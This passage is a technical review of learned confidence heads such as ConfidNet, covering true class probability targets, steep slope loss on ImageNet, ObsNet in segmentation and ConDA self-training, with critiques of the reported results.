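Training on correctness labels gives an AUPR-error 5 points higher and an AUROC 0.6 points higher than training on TCP, though the model trained on TCP accepts slightly fewer errors at the 95% threshold. Singh and colleagues conclude that continuous targets provide richer supervision than labels. Their results support this for TCP-alpha but not for TCP or the ratio, which are also continuous.

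Errors are common here, with one for every 2.2 right answers. If TCP's advantage comes from steadying the training when errors are scarce, that advantage should be smallest here. But the ratio did worse than TCP, although it did better than TCP on CamVid, so having many errors isn't enough to make the ratio the better target.

The classifier is surprisingly weak. Its macro-F1 is 0.69, while Kumar and colleagues reported 0.93 for the same network design on the second singer. They used six classes and Singh and colleagues used seven, which may explain part of the difference. The classifier's weakness could account for part of the heads' large lead over MCP.

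The split between training and test data is again unclear, and using frames increases the risk of a leak. Kumar and colleagues use 35-millisecond frames that start every 17.5 milliseconds, so each frame shares half of its audio with the next. Their ten-second clips can also overlap, because a clip starts early if the previous one cut an ornament short. In their results for the second singer, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.82 when the network had learned only from the first singer, which shows how much a familiar voice helps.

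Rejecting about 20% of the frames raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to about 0.95. If the ratio of 2.2 to 1 holds for the test frames, the best possible accuracy after rejecting 20% is 0.86. The test data may again contain fewer errors than the published ratio implies.

### Moving to a second corpus

Singh and colleagues also applied the raga classifier to Saraga, an independent collection of concert recordings, without retraining it. Its macro-F1 dropped from 0.89 to 0.76. They then compared MCP with the TCP-alpha head, before and after fine-tuning the head on some labelled excerpts from Saraga:

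| Score | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 73.38 | 60.39 | 80.61 |
| Head with plain regression | 52.83 | 80.14 | 88.56 |
| Enriched head, no Saraga labels | 87.50 | 40.16 | 62.61 |
| Enriched head, 5% of labels | 5.00 | 97.90 | 98.21 |
| Enriched head, 10% of labels | 3.12 | 97.28 | 98.78 |
| Enriched head, 20% of labels | 2.50 | 97.92 | 98.60 |
| Enriched head, 40% of labels | 2.25 | 98.77 | 99.36 |

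Without adaptation, the head's score fell from 99.46% on the first corpus to 62.61% on the new one, far below that of the classifier's own top probability (MCP), which lost only three points. A user who applied the head to a new archive without labels would have done much better with MCP.

Singh and colleagues don't say which corpus they used to train the plain-regression head. If it was the original corpus, the plain head transferred far better than the enriched one, which would suggest that the enriched head had learned details specific to that corpus.

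The recovery with 5% of the labels is less impressive than it looks. When Singh and Arora tested the same classifier on Saraga, they found only 23 recordings of the relevant ragas, and some ragas had just one. Five percent of 23 is about one recording, which is hardly enough to train a head to find errors in eleven ragas. The labelled excerpts more likely came from many recordings, in which case the head was probably tested on other parts of recordings it was trained on. This overlap is unavoidable for any raga that has a single recording and appears in both the training and test sets.

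Saraga's recordings average about 24 minutes, so 23 of them would give roughly 1,100 excerpts. The 5% sample would then be about 55 excerpts, with perhaps 13 errors. Raising the AUROC from 62.61% to 98.21% with 13 errors would be remarkable if the test recordings were new to the model, but much less so if they weren't.

### Target or training recipe?

Taken at face value, the raga results allow a rough division of the credit. Each cell gives AUPR-error and then AUROC:

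| Target | Plain regression | Enriched batches |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 25.35 / 85.11 | 83.13 / 97.37 |
| TCP-alpha | 74.30 / 91.26 | 95.96 / 99.46 |

How much of the gain comes from the new recipe and how much from the new target depends on which change comes first. Starting from plain TCP, the recipe adds 57.8 points of AUPR-error and the target then adds 12.8. In the opposite order, the target adds 49.0 and the recipe 21.7. The recipe contributes more to AUROC in either order, with 8.2 to 12.3 of the 14.4 points. Once the batches are enriched, changing the target adds only 2.1 AUROC points.

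In theory, enriching the batches shouldn't improve the ranking. If every error counts $w$ times, the ideal output for correctness labels becomes:

$$\frac{q_{\hat{y}}}{q_{\hat{y}} + w\,(1-q_{\hat{y}})}$$

This still increases with $q_{\hat{y}}$, so the order of the predictions stays the same. Any benefit must come from helping a network learn from limited data. The steep slope loss, a later alternative to squared error, is also meant to do this.

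Singh and colleagues list correctness labels as an alternative to enriched batches and give no raga result for the two together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the target. TCP-alpha with $\alpha = 5$ comes close to the missing comparison. Its targets are 1 for right predictions and less than 0.084 for errors, so it is almost a correctness label trained with squared error and enriched batches. It had an AUPR-error of 90.40% and an AUROC of 96.71%, compared with 83.13% and 97.37% for TCP under the same recipe. Correctness labels therefore probably work about as well as TCP when the training is the same, despite their earlier score of 25.92%.

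TCP scored one or two points higher than correctness labels on images, about the same on ragas, and lower on ornaments. TCP-alpha did best on both music tasks, but it beat a well-trained model using correctness labels by about 4 points of AUPR-error on ornaments and 6 on ragas, where it also had the benefit of tuning. These differences are small compared with the effect of the training recipe, and splitting the data by recording could change all of them.

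## What happens when the classifier makes few errors on its training data?

ConfidNet can learn to improve on MCP only from images that the classifier gets wrong. When the classifier gets an image right, the predicted class is the true class, so TCP equals MCP. If it gets every training image right, the head learns only to copy MCP, which the classifier already computes. Two NeurIPS reviewers of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues raised this problem, and one noted that people often train neural networks to zero training error.

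### How the target collapses into MCP

The head's loss over $N$ training images splits into a part for right predictions and a part for errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} \left(\hat{c}(x_i) - \mathrm{MCP}(x_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} \left(\hat{c}(x_i) - \mathrm{TCP}(x_i, y_i)\right)^2\right]$$

The head receives the classifier's penultimate features, which also determine the logits, so the maximum class probability (MCP) is a fixed function of the head's input. If the classifier makes no training errors, the loss has no terms for misclassified examples, and a large enough head can bring the loss to zero by reproducing MCP exactly.

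A few errors add little to the head's training loss. Suppose that 2,000 of 45,000 training images are errors with an MCP of 0.8 and a TCP of 0.1. A head that copies MCP has a loss of about 0.022, all of it from the errors. With only 20 such errors the loss is about 0.0002, so departing from MCP can barely reduce it.

Correctness labels, the ratio of TCP to MCP and TCP-alpha are even worse targets here. Without errors they all equal 1, so a head can fit them by giving every image the same score. A head that copies MCP still ranks images decently, but the classifier already provides MCP. The copy may also be worse, because MCP is close to 1 on most images that the classifier has memorised, so the head trains on few examples of the lower values it will need on new images.

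One reviewer asked whether Corbière and colleagues had stopped training their classifiers before the classifiers reached zero training error. They later reported that their CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.56% of its training images right, which suggests that they had. ConfidNet therefore had some errors to learn from, and its results may not hold for a classifier trained for longer.

### Training on held-out images

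The obvious remedy is to train the head on labelled images that were left out of the classifier's training. All three reviewers suggested a version of this, and Corbière and colleagues tested it by holding out 10% of the training data. The table gives AUPR-error in percent. The last column is an estimate of the number of errors in the held-out set, calculated by multiplying the classifier's error rate on new images by a tenth of the number of training images.

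| Classifier | MCP | Head trained on the training set | Head trained on held-out images | Held-out errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 47.25 | 59.72 ± 1.90 | 38.22 ± 2.26 | 120 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 36.08 | 45.45 ± 3.75 | 31.90 ± 2.42 | 50 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 46.20 | 48.64 ± 1.08 | 43.15 ± 1.69 | 340 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 ± 0.55 | 53.01 ± 1.06 | 440 |
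| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 ± 0.57 | 73.82 ± 0.76 | 1,700 |

The head trained on held-out images does worse than MCP on MNIST and SVHN. On the two CIFAR sets, it beats MCP and does about as well as the head trained on the training set. The same happened on the road scenes of CamVid, where the classifier makes many errors. Corbière and colleagues measured 50.28% for the head trained on the training set, 50.15% for the one trained on held-out images, and 48.53% for MCP.

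Their explanation is that a small held-out set doesn't provide more errors than the training set when the classifier is very accurate. The MNIST perceptron makes about 120 errors on 6,000 held-out images. If it gets 99% of the other 54,000 images right, it makes 540 errors on the training set. The held-out set would provide more errors only if training accuracy exceeded about 99.8%.

The held-out set also has a ninth as many images, so the drop on MNIST may come partly from having fewer correct predictions to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

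### More errors or more representative ones

CIFAR-100 is the most informative case because the classifier's accuracy differs so much between the two sets, at 95.56% on training images and 65.96% on held-out ones. With 45,000 training images and 5,000 held-out images, this gives:

| | Images | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 45,000 | 4.44% | about 2,000 |
| Held-out set | 5,000 | 34.04% | about 1,700 |

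The two sets have similar numbers of errors, and the two heads perform equally well within the spread across runs. The second head was trained on a ninth as many images, so each held-out image seems to have been more useful for training.

A likely reason is that errors on held-out images resemble the ones the classifier will make in use. The training images it still gets wrong after many passes may be unusual or mislabelled.

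The classifier's correct predictions on its training set are a bigger problem than the small number of errors. It gets about 34% of new images wrong but only 4% of its training images, so it probably gets roughly 30% of the training images right only because it trained on them. That is about 13,300 images, more than six times the number of training errors. Their true class probability (TCP) is high, so the head learns to predict high confidence for them, although the classifier would often fail on similar new images.

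Holding out more images would provide more errors, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier, making it less accurate. Corbière and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted classifiers about as accurate as those of the competing methods. They suggest that training the error predictor on held-out images could help most when the classifier's accuracy is low or moderate.

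A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues thought there could be better ways to use held-out data without losing accuracy. One possibility is cross-fitting, which splits the training set into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each on nine of them. Each classifier then supplies TCP values for the part it didn't see. On CIFAR-100 this would give at least 15,000 errors, and the classifier in use could still train on all the data. However, cross-fitting requires ten extra training runs, and the TCP values would come from classifiers slightly different from the one in use. The head's input would also have to come from an encoder that hadn't memorised the image. Corbière and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

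### The ImageNet experiment

In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested TCP on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They used two publicly available classifiers, the vision transformer ViT B/16 and the convolutional network ResNet-50. ViT classified 83.90% of the 50,000 validation images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 68.72% correctly.

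They trained a separate network to predict each classifier's errors. This predictor had a single linear output and started from the weights of either ViT or ResNet-50, giving four combinations of predictor and classifier. They trained it on the classifier's own training images with four losses: cross-entropy on correctness labels, focal loss on the same labels, squared error on TCP, and their new steep slope loss.

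The predictor trained on true class probability (TCP) accepted every wrong prediction. The researchers call this overfitting and attribute it to the large majority of correct predictions in the training data and the difficulty of telling errors apart in such varied photographs.

### Does accepting every error mean that the ranking is bad?

Whether a system accepts an error depends on its threshold as well as on how it ranks predictions. For cross-entropy, focal loss and steep slope loss, Luo and colleagues accept a prediction if its score is above 0.5 and reject it otherwise. For TCP they use two thresholds, taken from the guarantees proved for oracle TCP. A score above 0.5 counts as trustworthy and a score below $1/K$ as untrustworthy, where $1/K$ is 0.001 for a thousand classes.

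Even an ideal TCP network would hardly ever output a score below 0.001. Its output is at least the MCP multiplied by the chance that the prediction is right, so for a prediction with an MCP of 0.5, that chance would have to be less than 0.2%. At the same MCP, a prediction with a 10% chance of being right would score at least 0.05, even though it should clearly be rejected. The finding therefore means only that no error scored below 0.001. Some errors may have scored below 0.5, in which case the two-threshold rule neither accepted nor rejected them.

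Several other results from the same paper show how little these acceptance rates reveal about ranking. All values are percentages:

| Data and loss | Right predictions accepted | Errors rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TCP | 99.71 | 0.00 | 98.82 |
| MNIST, steep slope | 100.00 | 0.00 | 98.83 |
| CIFAR-10, TCP | 99.77 | 0.00 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-10, steep slope | 98.46 | 28.04 | 92.22 |
| ImageNet, ViT predictor on ResNet-50, TCP | 94.25 | 0.00 | 66.23 |
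| ImageNet, ViT predictor on ResNet-50, focal loss | 93.66 | 7.71 | 51.26 |
| ImageNet, ViT predictor on ViT, cross-entropy with errors weighted 20 times | 0.26 | 99.52 | 51.53 |

On MNIST, TCP rejects no errors at the standard thresholds, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions would reject 96.7% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, TCP and steep slope loss rank predictions about equally well, yet TCP rejects no errors and steep slope loss rejects 28%. On ImageNet, the predictor rejects more errors with focal loss than with TCP, although it ranks predictions barely better than chance. The predictor in the last row rejects almost all predictions, right or wrong.

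A user would choose the threshold on labelled held-out data anyway, so the ranking is what matters. The ImageNet rankings are still poor. Each cell gives AUROC and then AUPR-error, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Predictor | Classifier (error rate) | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | TCP | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT (16.1%) | 51.62 / 15.80 | 52.38 / 15.31 | 60.14 / 12.96 | 73.68 / 10.26 |
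| ViT | ResNet-50 (31.3%) | 51.24 / 30.90 | 51.26 / 30.97 | 66.23 / 23.56 | 74.31 / 20.91 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT (16.1%) | 53.43 / 14.74 | 52.37 / 14.98 | 55.55 / 14.12 | 64.34 / 11.69 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (31.3%) | 52.36 / 29.41 | 51.43 / 29.92 | 62.73 / 24.46 | 67.92 / 22.53 |

True class probability (TCP) has an AUROC 2 to 15 points higher than cross-entropy and focal loss in every combination. This supports the idea that TCP is easier to learn from than correctness labels when errors are scarce. Steep slope loss has an AUROC another 5 to 14 points higher than TCP.

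Luo and colleagues probably computed AUPR-error in the wrong direction on ImageNet, flagging the highest scores first. All sixteen figures are below the classifier's error rate, which is roughly the AUPR-error a random order would give, even though every AUROC is above 50%. AUPR-error also falls almost without exception as AUROC rises. Luo and colleagues attribute the low values to the share of predictions that each network accepts, but that share can't explain them, because AUPR-error depends only on the order of the scores. Steep slope loss has the lowest AUPR-error in every row, which would normally count against it. If the direction is reversed, the lower figures are better and agree with AUROC.

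### The steep slope loss

Steep slope loss uses correctness labels and penalises a high score on an error much more than a low score on a right prediction. The predictor outputs a number $z$, the signed distance of the image's features from a dividing plane. Right predictions should end up with positive values and errors with negative ones. With $C$ as the correctness label, the loss is:

$$\ell = C\left(e^{-\alpha^+ \frac{z}{1+|z|}} - e^{-\alpha^+}\right) + (1-C)\left(e^{\alpha^- \frac{z}{1+|z|}} - e^{-\alpha^-}\right)$$

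Luo and colleagues print the two signs before $z$ the other way round, but that would push correct predictions towards negative values, which contradicts their description.

The fraction $z/(1+|z|)$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss has an upper limit. The constants $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ set how steep the two curves are. The ViT predictor uses $\alpha^+ = 1$ and $\alpha^- = 3$, which limits the loss to about 2.4 on a correct prediction and 20 on an error. At $z = 1$, the loss is 0.24 if the prediction is correct and 4.43 if it is wrong, compared with 0.31 and 1.31 for cross-entropy.

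A short calculation shows what an ideal network would do with this loss. If a prediction has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected loss is lowest when:

$$\frac{z}{1+|z|} = \frac{1}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}\,\ln\frac{\alpha^+ q}{\alpha^-(1-q)}$$

If the right-hand side is above 1 or below −1, $z$ goes to infinity in that direction. Between these limits $z$ rises with $q$, so the ideal ranking is the same as for ordinary correctness labels. However, $z$ crosses zero, which corresponds to a score of 0.5, at $q = \alpha^-/(\alpha^+ + \alpha^-)$. This is 75% for the ViT predictor, compared with 50% under cross-entropy. Steep slope loss therefore sets a stricter threshold, which explains at least part of the increase in rejected errors.

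The threshold still fails to reject most errors. For the ViT predictor on the ViT classifier, it rejects 38% of the errors and 12% of the correct predictions. On 50,000 validation images, it rejects about 3,100 errors and 5,200 correct predictions.

### Is the ImageNet result a collapse into MCP?

If the TCP predictor had learned to copy MCP, it would rank errors about as well as MCP does. Luo and colleagues don't report MCP's performance on ImageNet, but its AUROC is probably higher than any in their table. When Geifman and El-Yaniv used MCP to accept 60% of ImageNet images, the classifier was wrong on 10% of those it accepted. If the classifier was wrong on 30% of all images, MCP accepted 54 of every 70 right predictions and 6 of every 30 errors. For a ROC curve of the usual shape, this gives an AUROC of around 79% or more. The best AUROC in Luo and colleagues' table is 74.31% for steep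 slope loss and 66.23% for TCP.

So the TCP predictor probably did worse than copying MCP, and a shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation. Too little training may explain more of the result. Luo and colleagues put a single linear layer on top of the encoder and trained each predictor for one pass through the data, to make the task challenging. The learning rate started at $10^{-5}$. Corbière trained a five-layer head for 100 passes before fine-tuning the encoder. Luo and colleagues also reused for TCP the training settings that had worked best for cross-entropy and focal loss.

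Another of their experiments suggests that the results depend heavily on the training setup. They combined cross-entropy with a standard class-balancing method, which weights a class with $n$ training examples in proportion to $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^n)$. AUROC rose from 51.62% to 65.56% with ViT as both predictor and classifier, and the balanced version beat TCP in all four combinations.

But with $\beta = 0.999$, the formula hardly balances anything on a dataset of this size. With 5,000 errors, a training error rate of only 0.4%, the weights for errors and correct predictions already differ by less than 1%. The improvement must have come from something else in the training, so the low scores of the unbalanced losses may be weak evidence against those losses. Simply giving errors 5 to 20 times the weight of correct predictions left AUROC at 51–52%.

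The study shows that a TCP predictor can perform badly on a large dataset, at least after one pass of training, but not that TCP fails on ImageNet in general.

### Making better use of the errors there are

One reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues suggested meta-learning, which trains a network so that what it learns on one set of examples also works on another. Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, applied this idea to ConfidNet. Each training step has three parts:

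1. Take a trial gradient step on one batch of images.
2. Measure the head's loss on a second batch with a different share of right predictions, chosen at random between 0 and 100%.
3. Return to the original weights and update them to reduce both losses.

With $\phi$ for the head's weights, $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the two batches and $\eta$ for the size of the trial step, the objective is:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathcal{L}(\phi, D_1) + \mathcal{L}\left(\phi - \eta \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\phi, D_1),\; D_2\right)$$

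A head that gives every prediction a high score does well on an ordinary batch but badly on one that is mostly errors, so the second term discourages this. Qu and colleagues report consistent improvements in image classification and in estimating depth from a single image. They also describe Li and colleagues' earlier extension of TCP, which uses a loss that puts more emphasis on uncertain predictions.

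The second batch still needs real errors. In each pass, Qu and colleagues use half of the training set and draw the second batches from half of that, so only about a quarter of the errors are available at a time, which would be roughly 500 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. If a classifier makes no training errors, every batch contains only correct predictions, and the method can't vary the share of errors.

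Error-enriched batches, which helped Singh and colleagues so much on ragas, have the same limit because they only reuse existing errors. Singh and colleagues also had far more errors to reuse than a classifier makes on a training set it has memorised.

### Can generated errors help?

Corbière and colleagues say that the small number of training errors limits their method, and they suggest generating more. In 2019 they proposed doing this as in adversarial training, by making small changes to images to fool the classifier. In the journal version they mention aggressive data augmentation, which could mean heavy cropping, blurring or recolouring.

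Distorting training images, for example by blurring them, would produce errors without requiring new labels. If the classifier labels a blurred photograph of a cat "dog", the correct label is still known, so the photograph's TCP can be computed as usual. This would provide low targets even if the classifier gets every original image right.

A head trained on distorted copies of images may learn to recognise the distortion. Suppose a classifier gets all 10,000 sharp training images right and 3,000 of their 10,000 blurred copies wrong. The head can reduce its loss considerably by scoring sharp images higher than blurred ones. It would not learn from this which sharp images the classifier will get wrong, which is what a user with sharp images needs to know.

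Distortion might still be useful if the images that the classifier gets wrong first are also the ones most like its ordinary mistakes. Kalita and Singh's experiment with small image changes is discouraging, but it used a fixed score, and a trained head might detect a pattern that the score did not capture.

There seems to be no published test, from 2025–2026 or earlier, of a TCP head trained on generated errors. Recent work on generated errors mostly concerns a different problem. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes augmentation that exposes a model to artificial failures as an effective strategy, but lists it separately from added heads such as ConfidNet. Training the classifier itself on distorted images changes its predictions, so the success of that training wouldn't show that the same images can teach a head to find a fixed classifier's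 errors.

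## How is it used in segmentation and domain adaptation?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Each pixel is a separate classification with its own softmax probabilities, MCP and TCP. In 2019, Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet to find wrongly classified pixels in road scenes. In the journal version, they adapted it to pick out reliable predictions on unlabelled photographs, then used those predictions as labels to train a new segmentation network.

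### From one score to a confidence map

For a whole image, ConfidNet's dense layers turn one list of features into one score. A segmentation network keeps its features in a grid, with a separate list for each position. Corbière and colleagues therefore replace the dense layers with 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same small dense layer at every position. If $f_c(i,j)$ is feature $c$ at position $(i,j)$, output $m$ of such a layer is:

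$$u_m(i,j) = b_m + \sum_{c} W_{mc}\, f_c(i,j)$$

The head applies the same $W_{mc}$ and $b_m$ at every position, so it can process an image of any size. It outputs a confidence map with one score per pixel, and training fits each score to that pixel's TCP as before. A 1×1 convolution doesn't combine neighbouring positions, but the encoder's features already carry information about the area around each pixel.

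### Finding wrong pixels on CamVid

Corbière and colleagues tested the confidence map on CamVid road scenes, using the segmentation network SegNet. All values are percentages. "Errors accepted" is again the share of errors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Score | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 63.87 | 48.53 | 84.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 62.95 | 49.35 | 84.58 |
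| Trust Score | not given | 20.42 | 68.33 |
| ConfidNet | 61.52 | 50.51 | 85.02 |

ConfidNet is best on all three measures, but its lead over MCP is only 2 points of AUPR-error and 0.6 of AUROC. Trust Score does very badly. Searching every training pixel for neighbours was too slow, so Corbière and colleagues had to search a small random sample instead.

Corbière measured an AUPR-error of 50.12% for ConfidNet's head on the frozen encoder, so about four fifths of ConfidNet's gain over MCP doesn't require the second encoder. The head also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.65% to 7.57%, though temperature scaling reduced it to 4.77%.

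Segmentation seems to solve the shortage of training errors, because each image contains so many pixels. A 2048 × 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a network that misclassifies 5% of them makes over 100,000 errors on that image.

These errors are far from independent, however. If the network mistakes a van for a truck, thousands of neighbouring pixels are wrong for the same reason. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $n$ equally correlated ones are worth:

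$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 between pixels, the 5,000 pixels of a van provide about as much information as two independent observations. CamVid has only 367 training images, so the head learns from far fewer distinct mistakes than there are misclassified pixels. The test results have the same limitation, with only 233 images, so any estimate of their uncertainty should treat whole images as the unit. Corbière and colleagues give neither such an estimate nor repeated runs for CamVid.

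### ObsNet and generated errors

*Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) presents ObsNet, the closest successor to ConfidNet in segmentation, which is designed to detect unfamiliar objects. Like ConfidNet, ObsNet is a second network that predicts the errors of a frozen one, but it learns from correctness labels instead of TCP. It has the same architecture as the segmentation network and receives the image and feature maps from several of that network's layers.

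Besnier and colleagues also generate errors for ObsNet to learn from, as Corbière and colleagues had suggested for ConfidNet. They choose a region of random shape and change its pixels slightly, in the direction that most increases the segmentation network's loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Seg}(x), y)\right) \Omega(x)$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. The segmentation network then misclassifies many of the altered pixels, and ObsNet learns to flag these errors. Altering images this way can provide as many errors as needed, even if the segmentation network makes almost none on its training images.

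They compared ObsNet with ConfidNet on ordinary CamVid images and on three datasets with objects missing from the training data. For one, they pasted animals into CamVid scenes. StreetHazards is a simulated town with objects such as dinosaurs and helicopters, and BDD Anomaly consists of real scenes with motorcycles and trains. The last column, from the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, repeats BDD Anomaly with a newer segmentation network, DeepLab v3+. All values are AUROC in percent:

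| Score | CamVid | CamVid with animals | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly, SegNet | BDD Anomaly, DeepLab v3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| ConfidNet | 88.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| ObsNet | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

ConfidNet beats MCP in four of the five columns. On ordinary CamVid images it leads by 4.2 points, compared with 0.6 in the 2019 experiment, even though both experiments used SegNet and MCP scored 84.4% in each. The difference probably comes from how the two groups trained ConfidNet, but neither group describes its training in enough detail to confirm this.

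ObsNet does best throughout, although the choice of target probably isn't the reason. Besnier and colleagues also trained a smaller observer on correctness labels, with an architecture modelled on ConfidNet's and no generated errors. On CamVid with animals it reached 85.3%, compared with ConfidNet's 85.1%, so replacing TCP with correctness labels made hardly any difference. The full architecture raised this to 89.1%, and adding generated errors brought it to 90.9%, so the larger network contributed about twice as much as the generated errors.

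The generated errors also improved results by 3.0 points on StreetHazards and 1.1 points on BDD Anomaly, which suggests that a TCP head could benefit from them too. ObsNet adds about as much computation and memory as a second segmentation network, but it is still 21 times faster than Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes.

With DeepLab v3+, ConfidNet scores slightly below MCP. Besnier and colleagues attribute this to the more accurate segmentation network leaving fewer errors to learn from. But BDD Anomaly has 6,688 training images, so even one wrong pixel in a thousand would leave millions of errors. If a shortage is the cause, it is more likely that too few of the errors are varied or resemble those on new images. The drop is also only half a point, from a single comparison.

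*FSNet* (2021) instead trains the segmentation network and its failure detector together. This lets the two adapt to each other, but the method can't be added to an existing classifier without retraining it.

### Training on a network's own predictions

Labelling every pixel of a photograph by hand is slow and expensive, whereas a video game can produce labelled street scenes automatically. But a network trained on game images does much worse on real photographs. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant to close this gap using labelled images from one setting, the source domain, and unlabelled images from another, the target domain.

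The usual measure of success is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels the network correctly gave that class, divided by the number that belong to the class, were given it by the network, or both. If 80 pixels in a scene show a train, and the network labels 100 pixels "train" and is right about 60 of them, the IoU is 60/(80 + 100 − 60), or 50%. mIoU is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

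Self-training is a popular method of adaptation. Corbière and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Train a segmentation network on the labelled source images, using an existing adaptation method.
2. Run it on the target images and keep its most confident predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together.
4. Optionally, repeat the process with the new network's predictions.

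Wrong pseudo-labels do harm because the new network is trained as if they were correct. If the first network labels a bus "truck", the new network's loss goes up whenever it gives "bus" a high probability on those pixels. A network tends to make the same mistake on many similar buses, so the new network learns that mistake more strongly than it would learn random mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

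Errors in the pseudo-labels can remove much of the benefit of adaptation. In figures that Corbière cites for an earlier method, the network had an mIoU of about 34% without adaptation. Pseudo-labels on 70% of the pixels raised it to about 48%, which is about half of the improvement from the same number of correct labels, which raised it to 63%.

A stricter threshold removes wrong pseudo-labels, but it also removes many correct ones on difficult objects, where the new network most needs examples. Self-training therefore needs a score that reliably ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, which ConfidNet is meant to provide.

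### How ConDA selects pseudo-labels

Corbière and colleagues call their version ConDA, for confidence learning in domain adaptation. It changes only how self-training selects pseudo-labels.

They start with a segmentation network already adapted to the target domain by AdvEnt, a 2019 adaptation method. They freeze it and train a confidence head on its features to estimate TCP on the labelled source images. The loss for this step, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$, is ConfidNet's squared error, summed over the pixels of each image and averaged over the images.

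The head has no labels for target images, where its estimates could be much worse. Corbière and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, a network that receives a confidence map and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a source image. With $C(x)$ for the confidence map of image $x$, and $N_s$ source and $N_t$ target images, the discriminator learns by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{n=1}^{N_s} \log D(C(x_{s,n})) - \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{n=1}^{N_t} \log\left(1 - D(C(x_{t,n}))\right)$$

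Training alternates between the discriminator and the head. The head's combined loss has a second term that falls when the discriminator takes a target map for a source map:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} - \frac{\lambda_{\text{adv}}}{N_t} \sum_{n=1}^{N_t} \log D(C(x_{t,n}))$$

The weight $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.001. If the discriminator can only guess, $D$ is 0.5 and the adversarial term is about 0.0007. The confidence loss is a sum over about two million pixels, so it would be tens of thousands even with a mean squared error of 0.01. The adversarial term would then have practically no effect, so the software presumably averages over pixels instead.

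ConDA also replaces the 1×1 convolutions with a head that processes several scales, because a street scene contains both large nearby objects and small distant ones. Four convolutions with 3×3 kernels run in parallel, each with a different spacing between the nine points it samples. A kernel that samples every sixth position covers a 13 × 13 area with only nine weights per feature. Each branch then has four ordinary convolutions. The head adds the branches' outputs, enlarges the sum to the size of the image and applies a sigmoid.

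Once the head is trained, every target pixel whose score exceeds a threshold gets its predicted class as a pseudo-label. The other pixels get no label and don't count in the retraining loss. That loss is AdvEnt's usual loss plus the cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels, which has a weight of 1.

Corbière and colleagues didn't fine-tune a second encoder for ConDA because it would have taken too much memory. As a result, the head adds only about 10% to the time needed to collect pseudo-labels. The finished segmentation network doesn't use the head, so it runs at its normal speed.

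### From a video game to real streets

In the main experiment, Corbière and colleagues adapted a segmentation model from GTA5, which has 24,966 labelled scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, to Cityscapes, which has real street photographs. They used 2,975 Cityscapes images without labels for training and another 500 for testing. The two datasets share 19 classes.

ConDA reached an mIoU of 49.9%, compared with 48.6% for ESL, the best earlier self-training method in the comparison, and 45.5% for AdvEnt alone. Much of the gain over AdvEnt came from a few classes. IoU for sidewalks rose from 33.1% to 56.9%, which accounts for 1.3 of the 4.4 points.

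The comparison with ESL doesn't isolate the value of learned confidence, because the methods differ in other ways. ESL, for example, selects pseudo-labels by entropy. Corbière's thesis gives a better comparison, in which only the selection of pseudo-labels changes. The table shows mIoU in percent. SYNTHIA is another synthetic dataset, Mapillary is another set of real street images, and AdaptSegNet and DADA are other adaptation methods.

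| Adaptation method | Source and target | No self-training | MCP | ConDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptSegNet | GTA5 to Cityscapes | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| AdvEnt | GTA5 to Cityscapes | 45.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| AdvEnt | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 41.2 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| AdvEnt | SYNTHIA to Mapillary | 65.2 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| DADA | SYNTHIA to Mapillary | 67.6 | 70.9 | 72.0 |

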